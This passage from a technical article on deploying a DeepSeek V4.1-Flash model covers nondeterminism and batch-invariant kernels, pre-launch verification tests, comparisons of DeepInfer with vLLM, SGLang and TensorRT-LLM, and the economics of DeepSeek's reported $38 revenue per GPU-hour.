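Converting the model's output back is just as error-prone. vLLM's code for DeepSeek-V3.2 shows that the model writes tool calls in its own markup, with a flag indicating whether each value is text. If a parser ignores the flag, the postcode 02139 could reach the tool as the number 2139.

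deepseek-recipe therefore deals with two common causes of bad answers, the prompt format and the parsing of tool calls. It can't correct low precision or an output limit that is too short.

### Why the same server can give different answers

Even a correctly configured server can answer the same question differently from one minute to the next, including at temperature 0. The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

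$$(1{,}230 + 4) + 4 \;\rightarrow\; 1{,}230 + 4 \;\rightarrow\; 1{,}230$$

$$1{,}230 + (4 + 4) \;\rightarrow\; 1{,}230 + 8 \;\rightarrow\; 1{,}240$$

In the first line, each 4 is too small to change the rounded total. In the second, the two 4s together are large enough. GPUs keep more digits, but the order of addition affects their results in the same way.

Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products. When a batch is large enough to keep all of the GPU's processing blocks busy, each block computes whole sums. A smaller batch would leave many blocks idle, so fast kernels split each sum among several blocks and add the partial results. Splitting a sum changes how it is rounded, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server.

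The differences are tiny, but they can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers in total.

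Such changes can affect accuracy as well as wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on SGLang changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%). *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites accuracy differences of up to nine percentage points for one 7-billion-parameter model across batch sizes, numbers of GPUs and GPU generations.

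### Batch invariance and what it costs

A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers for a request in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

The simplest way to keep results identical across batch sizes is to use one method for all of them, even when another would be faster. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a more elaborate approach for attention, which uses two kernels. One processes a whole sequence in a single block, and the other spreads a sequence over several blocks when some would otherwise be idle. The second adds its numbers in the same order as the first, so the results match exactly. For matrix multiplication, DeepSeek uses DeepGEMM instead of Nvidia's standard library and mostly avoids splitting sums.

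| System | Test | Time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's demonstration in vLLM | Qwen3-8B on one GPU | 1.6 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Two larger models on four H100s | 1.59 to 6.34 times |
| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | The same two models | 2.83 to 10.3 times |
| Detent | The same two models | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

The first row compares total running time, and the others compare the time per output token. Detent is faster because it keeps many of the fast kernels and fixes only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch. Xin and colleagues tuned it for each level of load, so an operator with changing traffic may see slightly slower results.

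DeepSeek calls the overhead of its attention method negligible and says its matrix multiplication matches or beats the usual approach in most major cases. The V4 paper doesn't report the overall slowdown, so operators would need to measure throughput with DeepInfer's batch-invariant mode on and off to find it.

### Deterministic sampling

Batch invariance keeps the probabilities the same, but at temperatures above 0 the engine still chooses tokens at random. Deterministic sampling makes those choices repeatable. The engine typically calculates its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that the operator can fix. If "of" has a probability of 70% and "no" has 30%, a random number of 0.65 selects "of" every time.

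Speculative decoding could make exact comparisons harder, because a busy server may check fewer draft tokens, which can change how it uses random numbers. These comparisons are therefore simplest at temperature 0.

DeepInfer offers both features only on Nvidia hardware, according to Riley, so operators with Ascend chips have to rely more on comparing scores.

### Why repeatable results are useful

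Repeatable results make debugging much easier. The previous section described how an overlapped scheduler could mix up two requests if it used the wrong map of the batch. In normal mode, an engineer who sees a changed answer can't easily tell whether this fault or harmless rounding caused it. With batch invariance on, the same request should give the same tokens, so any change is worth investigating.

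Exact matching also helps reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program scores them, and the training software makes the better ones more likely. The serving engine generates the answers, but the training software recalculates the probability of each token. If its probabilities differ from the engine's, it is in effect training on answers from a slightly different model. Xin and colleagues found that with standard settings, the probabilities matched exactly for only 1.0% to 47.7% of tokens. One of their training runs collapsed under those settings but stayed stable with exact matching.

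Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse, but a mathematical correction for the mismatch also prevented it. Companies that train models can therefore use that correction instead of batch invariance, and those that only serve V4.1-Flash don't need batch invariance for this purpose.

### A test before going live

Operators can't expect their deployment to match DeepSeek's API token for token. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found identical results only when the chip model, software, number formats and the way the model was split across chips all stayed the same. The test should therefore check for exact matches within the deployment and for similar scores between the deployment and the official API. Both must run the same version of the model with the same settings for temperature, reasoning effort and output length.

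1. **Compare the tokens.** Convert about 50 varied requests with deepseek-recipe and with the deployment's own software. Include long conversations, empty messages and earlier tool calls. The token sequences should be identical.
2. **Repeat fixed prompts.** Turn on batch invariance, set the temperature to 0 and run 100 prompts ten times each, first alone and then mixed with other traffic. The answers should not change.
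3. **Check tool calls.** Send several hundred requests to both services. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* does this for Kimi K2 by replaying fixed prompts and comparing the responses with stored official ones. Count how often each service calls a tool, and how often the call is valid. If 300 calls produce no invalid ones, the true failure rate is probably below 1%.
4. **Compare benchmark scores.** Include problems that need long answers, because Moonshot AI found that they expose cache faults and precision losses that short tests miss. Add long documents and the company's own tasks.

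In the second step, the operator should clear the cache before each exact comparison, because DeepSeek's bounded replay makes some results depend on where the cached part of the prompt ended. The operator can then do a separate run with cached prompts to check whether the scores stay the same, even if some words change.

Benchmarks also need repeated runs. Epoch AI tested gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got scores from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. A single run that scores three points below the official API is therefore weak evidence that the deployment differs from it. As a rough guide to the effort, Moonshot AI's full set of tests for Kimi took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

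| What the operator sees | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| Token sequences differ from those of deepseek-recipe | Prompt formatting |
| Answers change in mixed batches despite batch invariance | Scheduler, cache handling or a kernel that is not batch-invariant |
| The model rarely tries to call tools | Prompt formatting or missing tool descriptions |
| Tool calls appear as ordinary text in the response | Tool-call parser |
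| Answers stop in mid-sentence | Output or context limit |
| Answers are complete but much shorter than the official ones | Reasoning-effort setting |
| Scores are lower only on long answers | Numerical precision or cache faults |
| Scores fall only when part of the prompt comes from the cache | Cache storage or bounded replay |

If the scores are low and none of these checks explains why, the operator can feed the same text through a second framework, such as vLLM, and compare the probabilities of each token. Small differences are normal, but a large gap that starts at a particular token or context length shows engineers where to look. The first two steps are worth repeating after every software update, because in the *Bit-Exact* tests, major updates to kernel libraries shifted the model's internal results by 1% to 5%.

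## Choosing between DeepInfer, vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM

DeepInfer has three established open-source competitors: vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. All three can run many models, while DeepInfer runs one.

### The established frameworks

vLLM's best-known idea is to divide the KV cache into pages. A framework can't tell in advance how long an answer will be. Older systems therefore reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might produce. If they reserved space for 4,096 tokens and the answer had 300, 93% of the space went unused. vLLM splits the memory into small blocks, for example of 16 tokens, and gives a request a new block only when the last one is full. A table records where each request's blocks are, so they can be anywhere in memory. Each request then wastes at most 15 tokens' worth of space, which leaves room for a larger batch.

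vLLM is maintained by a large community and by Inferact, the company its team founded. In December 2025, the project reported 1,969 contributors and listed Meta, LinkedIn and Mistral among the companies using it in production.

SGLang comes from LMSYS, and its team has also founded a company, RadixArk. Baseten's *Inference Engines* dates SGLang's first release to December 2023. SGLang became known for RadixAttention, which keeps cached text in a tree. Text that many requests share, such as a chatbot's hidden instructions, is the trunk, and each conversation is a branch. SGLang compares a new request with the tree from the trunk outward and reuses the cache up to the first token that differs. When memory runs short, it removes the least recently used branches.

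Nvidia develops TensorRT-LLM for its own chips. JarvisLabs' *vLLM, SGLang, or TensorRT-LLM?* describes the original approach, in which engineers compile a model into a program for a particular GPU before they serve it. Because the model and chip are fixed in advance, the compiler can fuse operations and choose fast kernels. But a model with a new design can take longer to support. SemiAnalysis found that TensorRT-LLM, unlike vLLM and SGLang, ran V4-Pro poorly at first. By September 2026, it was one of the engines used for the V4-Pro results in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300*.

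These ideas no longer distinguish the frameworks very clearly. For example, vLLM now reuses shared prefixes, and SGLang divides its cache into pages. The textbook chapter *Production LLM Serving Systems* warns that feature gaps tend to close over time.

### DeepInfer's ancestry and what others can reuse

Park noted that DeepSeek first built DeepInfer mainly on vLLM and took ideas from SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. The Chinese technology outlet APPSO reported that the vLLM project's official account thanked DeepSeek for giving the code back under the Apache 2.0 licence.

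vLLM's developers can't simply merge that code, though. DeepSeek said in April 2025 that its copy of vLLM was more than a year old, so it must have come from vLLM's original engine. vLLM has since replaced that engine, and it deleted the last of the old code in version 0.11.0. Some of the component names that Leiphone found in DeepInfer, such as LLMEngine and SchedulerOutputs, also appeared in the old engine. If DeepInfer grew out of the 2024 copy, developers who want its scheduler in today's vLLM would have to rewrite it.

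Kernels are easier to share because a framework can call them without adopting the rest of the engine. vLLM's guide to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses DeepSeek's MegaMoE for the experts, DeepSelect for picking cache entries and a version of FlashMLA for attention. All three come from libraries that DeepSeek publishes separately, and the guide mentions no code from DeepInfer's own scheduler.

vLLM also chooses kernels according to the load. In the guide's single-server settings for B300s, the tests with up to 64 clients use attention kernels from FlashInfer, and those with 128 and 192 clients use FlashMLA. DeepSeek's kernels therefore seem to be most useful to busy services.

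### Support for V4.1-Flash

The table compares the frameworks as of late October 2026, but also includes DeepSeek's December release for Ascend. It lists general features for TensorRT-LLM because Nvidia's support for V4.1-Flash and DSpark is unconfirmed.

| | DeepInfer | vLLM | SGLang | TensorRT-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version for V4.1-Flash | Code from 20 October, Ascend production code from 1 December | 0.31.0 or later | Preview image | Unconfirmed |
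| Models | V4.1-Flash only | Most open-weight models | Many open-weight models | Many, including V4-Pro |
| Chips | Nvidia Blackwell data-centre GPUs, Huawei Ascend 950 | Nvidia H200 and Blackwell, AMD MI300X to MI355X | Nvidia H200 and Blackwell, AMD MI355X | Nvidia only |
| API server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disaggregation | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cache storage outside the chips | No | Main memory and files | Main memory and Mooncake | Main memory |
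| DSpark | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unconfirmed |
| Batch invariance | Yes, on Nvidia chips | Not documented for this model | No | Unconfirmed |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Maintenance | DeepSeek | Community and Inferact | LMSYS and RadixArk | Nvidia |

vLLM is the easiest to install. Support for the model's design arrived in version 0.30.0, and 0.31.0 added a fix for moving the cache off the chips. SGLang had worked with the model since September, but only through a preview image. In late October, SGLang's documentation still warned that a normal installation couldn't serve it.

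Artificial Analysis publishes the settings behind its hardware benchmark. For V4.1-Flash on its new Vera Rubin systems, Nvidia submitted settings that use vLLM rather than its own TensorRT-LLM, so an operator who prefers TensorRT-LLM should check its release notes for this model before planning around it.

vLLM also runs on much less hardware than DeepSeek's recommended minimum of 128 GPUs. The published model files store the routed experts with four bits per parameter, so two B200s are enough if the Engram tables are in ordinary memory. The guide even describes a desktop machine with a single GB300, which keeps part of the experts in ordinary memory too. It produced 90.5 tokens per second for one stream of prose and about 420 in total for 16. That is slow for 16 users but quite usable for one or two developers.

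All three frameworks with confirmed support include DSpark, but they don't all check drafts selectively. vLLM does on Nvidia chips, but on AMD chips it always checks all five proposals. SGLang's high-throughput settings turn DSpark off, because in large batches its fixed overhead per step outweighs its benefit. With disaggregation, SGLang allows DSpark only with a fixed number of checks. vLLM's layouts that use Dynamo, Nvidia's coordination software, also turn off selective checking. A large service on one of these layouts could therefore still gain something from DeepInfer. DeepSeek puts the benefit of selective checking there at 4% to 7%.

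The frameworks also differ in their reasoning defaults. If a request doesn't specify a reasoning setting, V4.1-Flash reasons before answering in vLLM but answers immediately in SGLang. DeepSeek's API and SGLang set "high" effort to 75, while vLLM sets it to 50. A company that switches frameworks and overlooks these differences might blame the new framework for worse answers or a higher bill.

### What the speed tests show

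Nobody appears to have published a direct speed comparison between DeepInfer and another framework. The best public data on V4.1-Flash comes from InferenceX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark formerly called InferenceMAX. Its agent test, AgentX, replays real coding sessions. In runs with DeepSeek's V4 models, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 input tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*.

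The results below come from two versions of SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, from late September and 11 November. They give the cost per million tokens, counting input and output together, for a very large cloud company that owns its chips. All use four-bit precision. SemiAnalysis fixes the speed each user gets, so the number of concurrent users differs between results.

| Chip | September, 50 tokens per second per user | November, 100 tokens per second per user |
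|---|---|---|
| B300 | $0.004, vLLM | $0.001, vLLM |
| GB300 | $0.006, vLLM | $0.001, vLLM |
| AMD MI355X | $0.006, vLLM | $0.003, vLLM |
| GB200 | $0.015, SGLang | No result |

These costs are low partly because nearly all the tokens are input, much of it already in the cache. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives a price of $2.26 per hour for a B300, so $0.001 per million tokens means about 630,000 tokens per second per GPU. Because the costs per token are rounded, the true speed could be anywhere from 420,000 to 1.3 million tokens per second, and an MI355X might cost anywhere from 1.7 to seven times as much per token as a B300.

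vLLM produced every November result for this model, but the page lists only the best engine on each chip, so SGLang could be far behind or almost level. Across all the models that SemiAnalysis ran on AgentX, SGLang accounted for 22 of the 28 November results. A company that serves several models may therefore find that its best framework for V4.1-Flash is not its best for the others.

The established frameworks are also improving quickly. At 100 tokens per second per user, the cost on B300s and GB300s fell by 56% between 2 October and 11 November. SemiAnalysis counts more than 70 code changes guided by AgentX in vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM and related projects. These changes are good for users whose traffic resembles AgentX, but they also mean developers have tuned the software to this test, which DeepInfer's developers may not have done.

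Rankings can change within days. On V4-Pro, SGLang on AMD's MI355X matched vLLM on Nvidia's B200 in performance per dollar until 21 August, and the order then changed within a week. Operators should use the latest results for their exact chip and model, and check again before a large purchase.

### Why most published speeds are hard to compare

SGLang reached about 11,200 tokens per second per GPU with V4-Pro on GB300s in June, according to PyTorch. For the same model on B300s in September, SemiAnalysis reports a cost of $0.009 per million tokens with vLLM, the best engine, which works out to about 70,000 tokens per second per GPU. Both tests used four-bit precision and gave each user about 50 tokens per second, so vLLM might look six times as fast.

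The workloads explain much of the difference. PyTorch's test used prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. AgentX has prompts about ten times as long, and reusing a cached token takes far less work than prefilling a new one. The date of a test also matters a lot, since SGLang's result was five times its April speed of about 2,200.

Even two tests on the same machine can mislead. Helix's *SGLang vs DwarfStar vs vLLM+DSpark* (2026) reports a total of 653 tokens per second with SGLang and 946 with vLLM when V4-Flash served a group of coding agents at eight-bit precision on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. But Helix names DSpark only in the vLLM result. If SGLang ran without it, some or all of vLLM's 45% lead could come from DSpark's speculative decoding.

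DeepSeek's own charts can't be compared directly with the InferenceX figures. For B200s, the charts show the output of the decode chips alone, with 64 chips working together on contexts of about 130,000 tokens. The InferenceX figures count input as well as output, include prefill, and have no V4.1-Flash result for the B200 at either speed. Converting between them would require guessing the cache hit rate and the number of prefill chips, and errors in those guesses could easily be larger than any real difference between the frameworks.

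### How to run a fair comparison

DeepInfer has no API server, so an offline test is the easiest place to start. An operator could take 2,000 prompts from its own logs and run them through each framework on the same eight B200s. Every framework should load the same version of the model. DeepInfer loads the October update by default, while many published vLLM tests used the September version, which tends to write longer answers.

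The settings for reasoning, temperature and maximum output also have to match. Kernels can differ, because choosing good ones is part of what a framework does. According to SGLang's documentation, overriding the automatic choice of kernels is the most common cause of disappointing speed. Each framework also needs time to warm up. On the desktop GB300, vLLM spent 75 to 90 minutes tuning its kernels the first time it started.

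Speed comparisons that involve speculative decoding need particular care. In some InferenceX tests on AMD's chips, vLLM uses an assumed average of 3.51 tokens per step instead of accepting or rejecting the drafted tokens. This makes runs easier to repeat, but it hides any difference in how many drafted tokens the main model accepts. In a comparison with DeepInfer, each framework should check its drafts properly.

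A test for live users also needs a latency limit. For example, 95% of requests might have to receive their first token within two seconds and at least 100 tokens per second after that. The operator replays the same requests with the same timing, adds users until a framework misses the limit, and records the throughput just before that point. With $n$ chips at a price of $r$ dollars per chip-hour and a throughput of $t$ tokens per second, the cost per million tokens is

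$$\frac{n \times r}{3{,}600 \times t} \times 1{,}000{,}000$$

SemiAnalysis puts the ownership cost of a B200 at $1.73 per hour, so eight cost $13.84 per hour. A framework that produces 40,000 output tokens per second on them would cost about 9.6 cents per million output tokens, and one that produces 44,000 would cost 8.7 cents. The chip count must include the chips used for prefill. Some InferenceX results for disaggregated systems divide throughput by only the prefill or only the decode chips, so they are not comparable with results for a whole system.

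The cache makes the live test harder because vLLM and SGLang can store old sessions in main memory, while DeepInfer needs a cache store that the operator has to build. The operator could run the test once with every framework limited to the chips' own memory, to compare the engines, and again with each complete system, to find out what the operator would pay.

### Which framework suits which operator

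A team that needs an API now should start with vLLM. Its normal release supports V4.1-Flash, it runs on Nvidia and AMD chips, and it has the lowest published costs for the model. A team that already uses SGLang has less reason to switch if it can accept a preview image. SGLang's developers ran 32 prompts on both their disaggregated setup and a single server, and the output tokens were identical.

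For a host with hundreds of Blackwell chips, the choice depends on how much faster DeepInfer is. At $1.73 per hour each, 512 B200s cost about $7.8 million a year. If DeepInfer raised throughput by 5%, the host could do the same work for about $370,000 less. That would barely pay for the engineers needed to build and maintain the missing server, cache store and load balancer. With 5,000 chips, the same gain would be worth about $3.6 million a year, and the project could make sense. The host should first run the offline comparison, which needs none of the missing parts. If DeepInfer is only a few per cent faster, vLLM may catch up before the rest of the service is ready.

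The case for DeepInfer is stronger on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek runs it in production on the Ascend 950 and has published that code, while vLLM's guide to V4.1-Flash covers only Nvidia and AMD. Huawei also demonstrated V4 on its chips on launch day, so its own software is worth testing against DeepInfer if it supports V4.1-Flash. DeepInfer won't help owners of older Ascend chips.

Researchers who run large batches on Blackwell GPUs have perhaps the best reason to choose DeepInfer, since they don't need an API server. DeepInfer's batch-invariant mode is also hard to replace, because SGLang's deterministic mode doesn't work with V4.1-Flash and SGLang's results can change with the batch. Researchers with H200s will need vLLM or SGLang.

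Even reinforcement learning can work without exact repeatability. LMSYS trained V4.1-Flash on mathematics problems with SGLang and a training framework called Miles, using 16 GB300s. The two programs' probabilities for the same tokens differed by about 2% on average. The gap showed no sustained growth over the first 80 steps, while the average score rose from 0.51 to 0.78. Answers were at most 2,000 tokens long, so training on longer agent tasks might be less stable.

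Framework developers can benefit most from the parts of DeepInfer that aren't available as separate libraries. One is the two-stage vote that keeps a group of chips synchronized when only some of them have a prompt to process. Another is the code that matches requests between two batches while the number of accepted tokens is still unknown. vLLM and SGLang already have their own ways of doing this matching, so their developers may learn more from comparing the designs than from copying DeepInfer's code.

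## Working out cost and revenue per GPU-hour

Whichever framework an operator chooses, it has to earn back the cost of the chips. DeepSeek's deployment Q&A contains two figures about its own chips: one cluster processes 155 trillion tokens a day, and at off-peak prices it brings in $38 per GPU-hour. The figures drew more attention than the code did, according to Liu (2026), in the Chinese-language *One Card Brings In $38 an Hour!*

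DeepSeek has not said how many GPUs or clusters it has, as iFeng pointed out on the day of the release. Its price list allows a rough estimate.

### DeepSeek's prices

| Per million tokens | Off-peak | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| New input | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 |

These prices date from the launch of V4.1-Flash in September, and the October update did not change them, according to the hosting company Yotta Labs (2026). The yuan prices in Zhidongxi's Chinese-language launch report (2026) match them at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

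A version of DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* from before V4.1-Flash defines peak hours as 01:00–04:00 and 06:00–10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, which are office hours in China. If the hours have not changed, a US company whose staff work nine to five pays the off-peak price throughout the working day.

The $38 figure values every token at the off-peak price. (Wallstreetcn refers to off-peak electricity prices, but the discount is on tokens.) Peak hours make up 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so with constant traffic, charging double during them would raise the figure to about $46.

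### How many GPUs the figures imply

The cluster's daily revenue equals the number of tokens times their average price. It also equals the number of GPUs times $38 times 24 hours. If $p$ is the average price in dollars per million tokens, then

$$\text{GPUs} = \frac{155{,}000{,}000 \times p}{38 \times 24} = \frac{155{,}000{,}000 \times p}{912}$$

An average price of $0.01 gives about 1,700 GPUs.

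The average can be that low only if nearly all the tokens are cached input. Even if the model wrote no output, 95% of the tokens would have to be cached to bring the average down to $0.01. If 1% of the tokens were output, 98% would have to be cached, because an output token costs 200 times as much as a cached one.

The table gives estimates for four kinds of traffic. The third row uses a mix that Zephyr, a technology investment researcher, assumed in a post on X.

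| Traffic | Cached input | New input | Output | Average price per million tokens | GPUs implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with no cache (hypothetical) | 0% | 80% | 20% | $0.24 | 41,000 |
| Median GitHub Copilot call | 92.3% | 7.3% | 0.4% | $0.016 | 2,700 |
| Zephyr's assumption | 97% | 2% | 1% | $0.012 | 2,000 |
| Median coding-agent step in TraceLab | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | $0.005 | 870 |

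DeepSeek's own traffic probably resembles the third row. In the December figures for its Ascend chips, 97.2% of input tokens came from the cache, and CFi's Chinese-language report on the release (2026) gives 96% for October. If 1% of all tokens are output, these rates imply about 2,200 and 2,500 GPUs, respectively. When DeepSeek launched the model, it invited enquiries from anyone planning a deployment with "2,000 GPUs + a storage cluster", which may describe a unit like its own.

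With 2,000 GPUs, each one would handle about 900,000 tokens per second. Nearly all of those tokens would come from the cache, so each GPU would only have to process about 18,000 new input tokens and generate 9,000 output tokens per second. DeepSeek's published B200 speeds are roughly 80,000 input tokens and 16,000 output tokens per second, so input would take up 22% of the GPU's time and output 56%. The two headline figures are at least consistent with each other and with DeepSeek's benchmarks, though all of these numbers come from DeepSeek.

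### Testing the claims of 95% margins

Zephyr used the same speeds to estimate DeepSeek's profit, as Long describes in a Chinese-language Wallstreetcn article. In one second, a decode chip produces 16,000 output tokens. In Zephyr's mix, these come with 32,000 new input tokens and about 1.55 million cached ones. A prefill chip processes the new input tokens in 0.4 seconds, so all the tokens together take 1.4 seconds of chip time. They sell for 1.9 cents, which works out to revenue of $49 per GPU-hour.

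That is the maximum with every chip busy. DeepSeek's $38 is 78% of it, and Zephyr then used the lower figure. The margin, meaning the share of revenue left after paying for the chip, is

$$\text{margin} = 1 - \frac{\text{hourly cost}}{38}$$

| Cost per GPU-hour | What the cost represents | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | Zephyr's lowest assumption | 96.1% |
| $1.73 | Owning a B200 | 95.4% |
| $2.31 | Owning a GB300 | 93.9% |
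| $4.00 | Renting, upper end of the usual range | 89.5% |
| $6.00 | Zephyr's highest assumption | 84.2% |
| $10.00 | Full cost of running a service, as assumed by Tencent Tech | 73.7% |

The GB300 figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, and both ownership costs apply to very large cloud companies. Long puts the rent for a top GPU outside China at $2 to $4 an hour. Blackwell chips probably rent near the upper end of that range, because they are newer and their rents were rising in October.

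A margin above 95% requires a cost below $1.90 per hour, which only a large company that owns its chips is likely to reach. A margin above 90% requires a cost below $3.80 per hour, which some companies that rent chips could also reach. The arithmetic behind the claims on social media is therefore roughly right.

The $38 of revenue per GPU-hour is the weak point. Tencent Tech, in the Chinese-language *$38: DeepSeek Works Out How to Make Money*, calls it theoretical billing, meaning the number of tokens multiplied by the public price. DeepSeek has not disclosed what hardware the cluster uses, what it costs or what share of the traffic customers pay for. If a third of the tokens went to people who pay nothing, revenue would be about $25 per GPU-hour, and the margin at a cost of $4 per GPU-hour would fall from 89.5% to 84%.

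The $38 figure is also for a particular set of chips. The headline of Zhao's article on DeepSeek's Ascend deployment gives 118 yuan (about $18) per card per hour, a little under half as much, which is in line with the Ascend's lower throughput.

### The 545% margin of 2025

DeepSeek made a similar disclosure in the service overview that ended its Open Source Week. It published the overview on 1 March 2025, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*.

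Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* gives the figures for V3 and R1 over 24 hours. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per hour for each H800 and arrived at a cost of $87,072 a day, which implies about 1,800 GPUs. At list prices, the tokens were worth $562,027. The profit was therefore 545% of the cost:

$$\frac{562{,}027 - 87{,}072}{87{,}072} \approx 5.45$$

The 2025 profit of 545% can't be compared directly with a 95% margin, because it is a percentage of cost rather than revenue. As a percentage of revenue, the 2025 profit was 84.5%. As a percentage of cost, the profit on $38 of revenue at a cost of $2 would be 1,800%.

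Revenue per GPU-hour is a fairer comparison. In 2025 it was $12.91, so the new figure is almost three times as high. The increase probably comes partly from newer chips and partly from a model that has a smaller cache and needs less compute for prefill. How much DeepInfer contributed is unknown.

DeepSeek called the 2025 revenue theoretical and said that actual revenue was "substantially lower" because the calculation applied R1's price to every token although V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and customers got discounts at night. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek's 'Theoretical' Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) praised the company's openness but treated the figures as a potential path to profit.

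The $38 figure uses the off-peak price throughout, which avoids the problem with discounts. It probably still includes free use, because DeepSeek describes its chatbot and agent traffic together and has not said that it excluded it.

### What revenue per GPU-hour leaves out

Storage is the most obvious missing cost, because DeepSeek's low prices depend on its cache. In Zephyr's mix, cached tokens bring in about $9 of the $38 while using very little chip time, but they require a storage system of about 100 PiB, or 56 TB for each of 2,000 GPUs. At an assumed price of $300 per terabyte and a life of four years, the drives would cost about $0.48 per GPU-hour, which would lower the margin by just over one percentage point. The machines, the network and the spare copies would add to that cost.

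Staff cost per GPU-hour depends heavily on scale. If 20 engineers at an assumed $300,000 a year look after 2,000 GPUs, they add $0.34 to each GPU-hour. For a small host with five such engineers and 64 GPUs, the figure would be $2.68, which is more than a large company's hourly cost of owning the chip.

Idle capacity is harder to estimate. If the $38 is an average over whole days, it already includes the cluster's quiet hours, but not chips that DeepSeek keeps in reserve elsewhere. A smaller host would usually have more idle time, because a few customers in one time zone tend to be busy at the same hours.

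Research is probably the largest omitted cost. Tencent Tech cites Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $8 billion on inference. DeepSeek also has to pay for training V4.1-Flash and its successors out of what it earns from inference. According to APPSO, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company set prices according to its costs, without subsidising customers or making excessive profits. Earning 95% after all costs would break that rule, but the need to pay for training may explain how such high margins fit with it.

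Tencent Tech reports that CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, lost $626 million on revenue of $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its profit margin before interest, depreciation and similar items was 59%, but depreciation (the gradual loss of value of its equipment) and interest on its debts took up 79% of revenue. CoreWeave sells computing time rather than tokens, so its results don't test DeepSeek's figure, but a host that borrows to buy Blackwell chips faces the same two costs.

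### Jensen Huang's response and DeepSeek's annual revenue

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the investor Gavin Baker took part in a Yahoo Finance interview on 21 October. Baker pointed out that $38 was far above the rent for a GPU and suggested that this might be why Blackwell rents had risen for 17 trading days in a row. Zhao Ying's Chinese-language report on the interview, *Jensen Huang Responds on Key Issues*, appeared the next day.

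Huang did not say whether the figure or the margins were realistic, but answered that demand could solve the industry's finance and supply problems. Huang also said that GPUs last seven or eight years, rather than the four that investors usually assume. If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, doubling its life from four years to eight would cut the cost from $1.14 to $0.57 an hour. That matters a great deal to a company like CoreWeave, but it would add only 1.5 percentage points to the margin of a host that really earned $38 an hour. Huang's company benefits when lenders believe that its chips keep their value.

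Baker's explanation for the rising rents is plausible, but such a large gap between revenue and rent also counts against the boldest claims. If any host could earn $38 an hour from a chip that rents for $4, hosts would outbid one another until the rent was much higher. Most hosts either can't run the model as efficiently as DeepSeek or can't find enough customers.

DeepSeek doesn't publish its accounts. A Wallstreetcn headline on 24 September, citing an unnamed report, said that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. At $38 an hour, a GPU would bring in about $333,000 a year, so about 3,000 GPUs would earn $1 billion. With Zephyr's mix, the tokens from the cluster in DeepSeek's Q&A would be worth about $670 million a year at list prices. If DeepSeek has two or more clusters of that size, the total is well above the reported revenue, as expected if many users pay nothing. The two figures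 are also about a month apart, and a fast-growing company's revenue can change a lot in that time.

### When self-hosting costs more than the API

An operator breaks even when the tokens its chips process would have cost as much from the API as the chips do. If a chip costs $c$ dollars per hour and could process tokens worth $v$ dollars per hour at full load, the load has to reach

$$u = \frac{c}{v}$$

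Tencent Tech assumes a full cost of $10 per GPU-hour and uses DeepSeek's figure of $38 worth of tokens per GPU-hour, which gives a break-even load of 26.3%. Few operators would match DeepSeek's efficiency, however. If the same chip could process only $19 worth of tokens per hour, it would need a load of 53% to break even.

If a US company has 200 programmers and each programmer's coding agents make 500 model calls per working day, the company makes 100,000 calls a day. If every call resembled the median GitHub Copilot call, with 63,000 cached input tokens, 5,000 new ones and 247 output tokens, DeepSeek would charge about $0.0011 per call off-peak, or $109 a day. That comes to about $2,300 for a month with 21 working days. The true bill would be higher, because some calls are much longer than the median.

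Yotta Labs considers a machine with eight GPUs the practical minimum for running V4.1-Flash. Eight B200s at $4 an hour each cost $23,400 a month:

| Option | Cost per month | Calls per programmer per day to break even |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's API, 500 calls each | $2,300 | – |
| Eight B200s, rented all month | $23,400 | 5,100 |
| Eight B200s, rented for 10 hours on working days | $6,700 | 1,500 |
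| Two B200s, rented all month | $5,800 | 1,300 |

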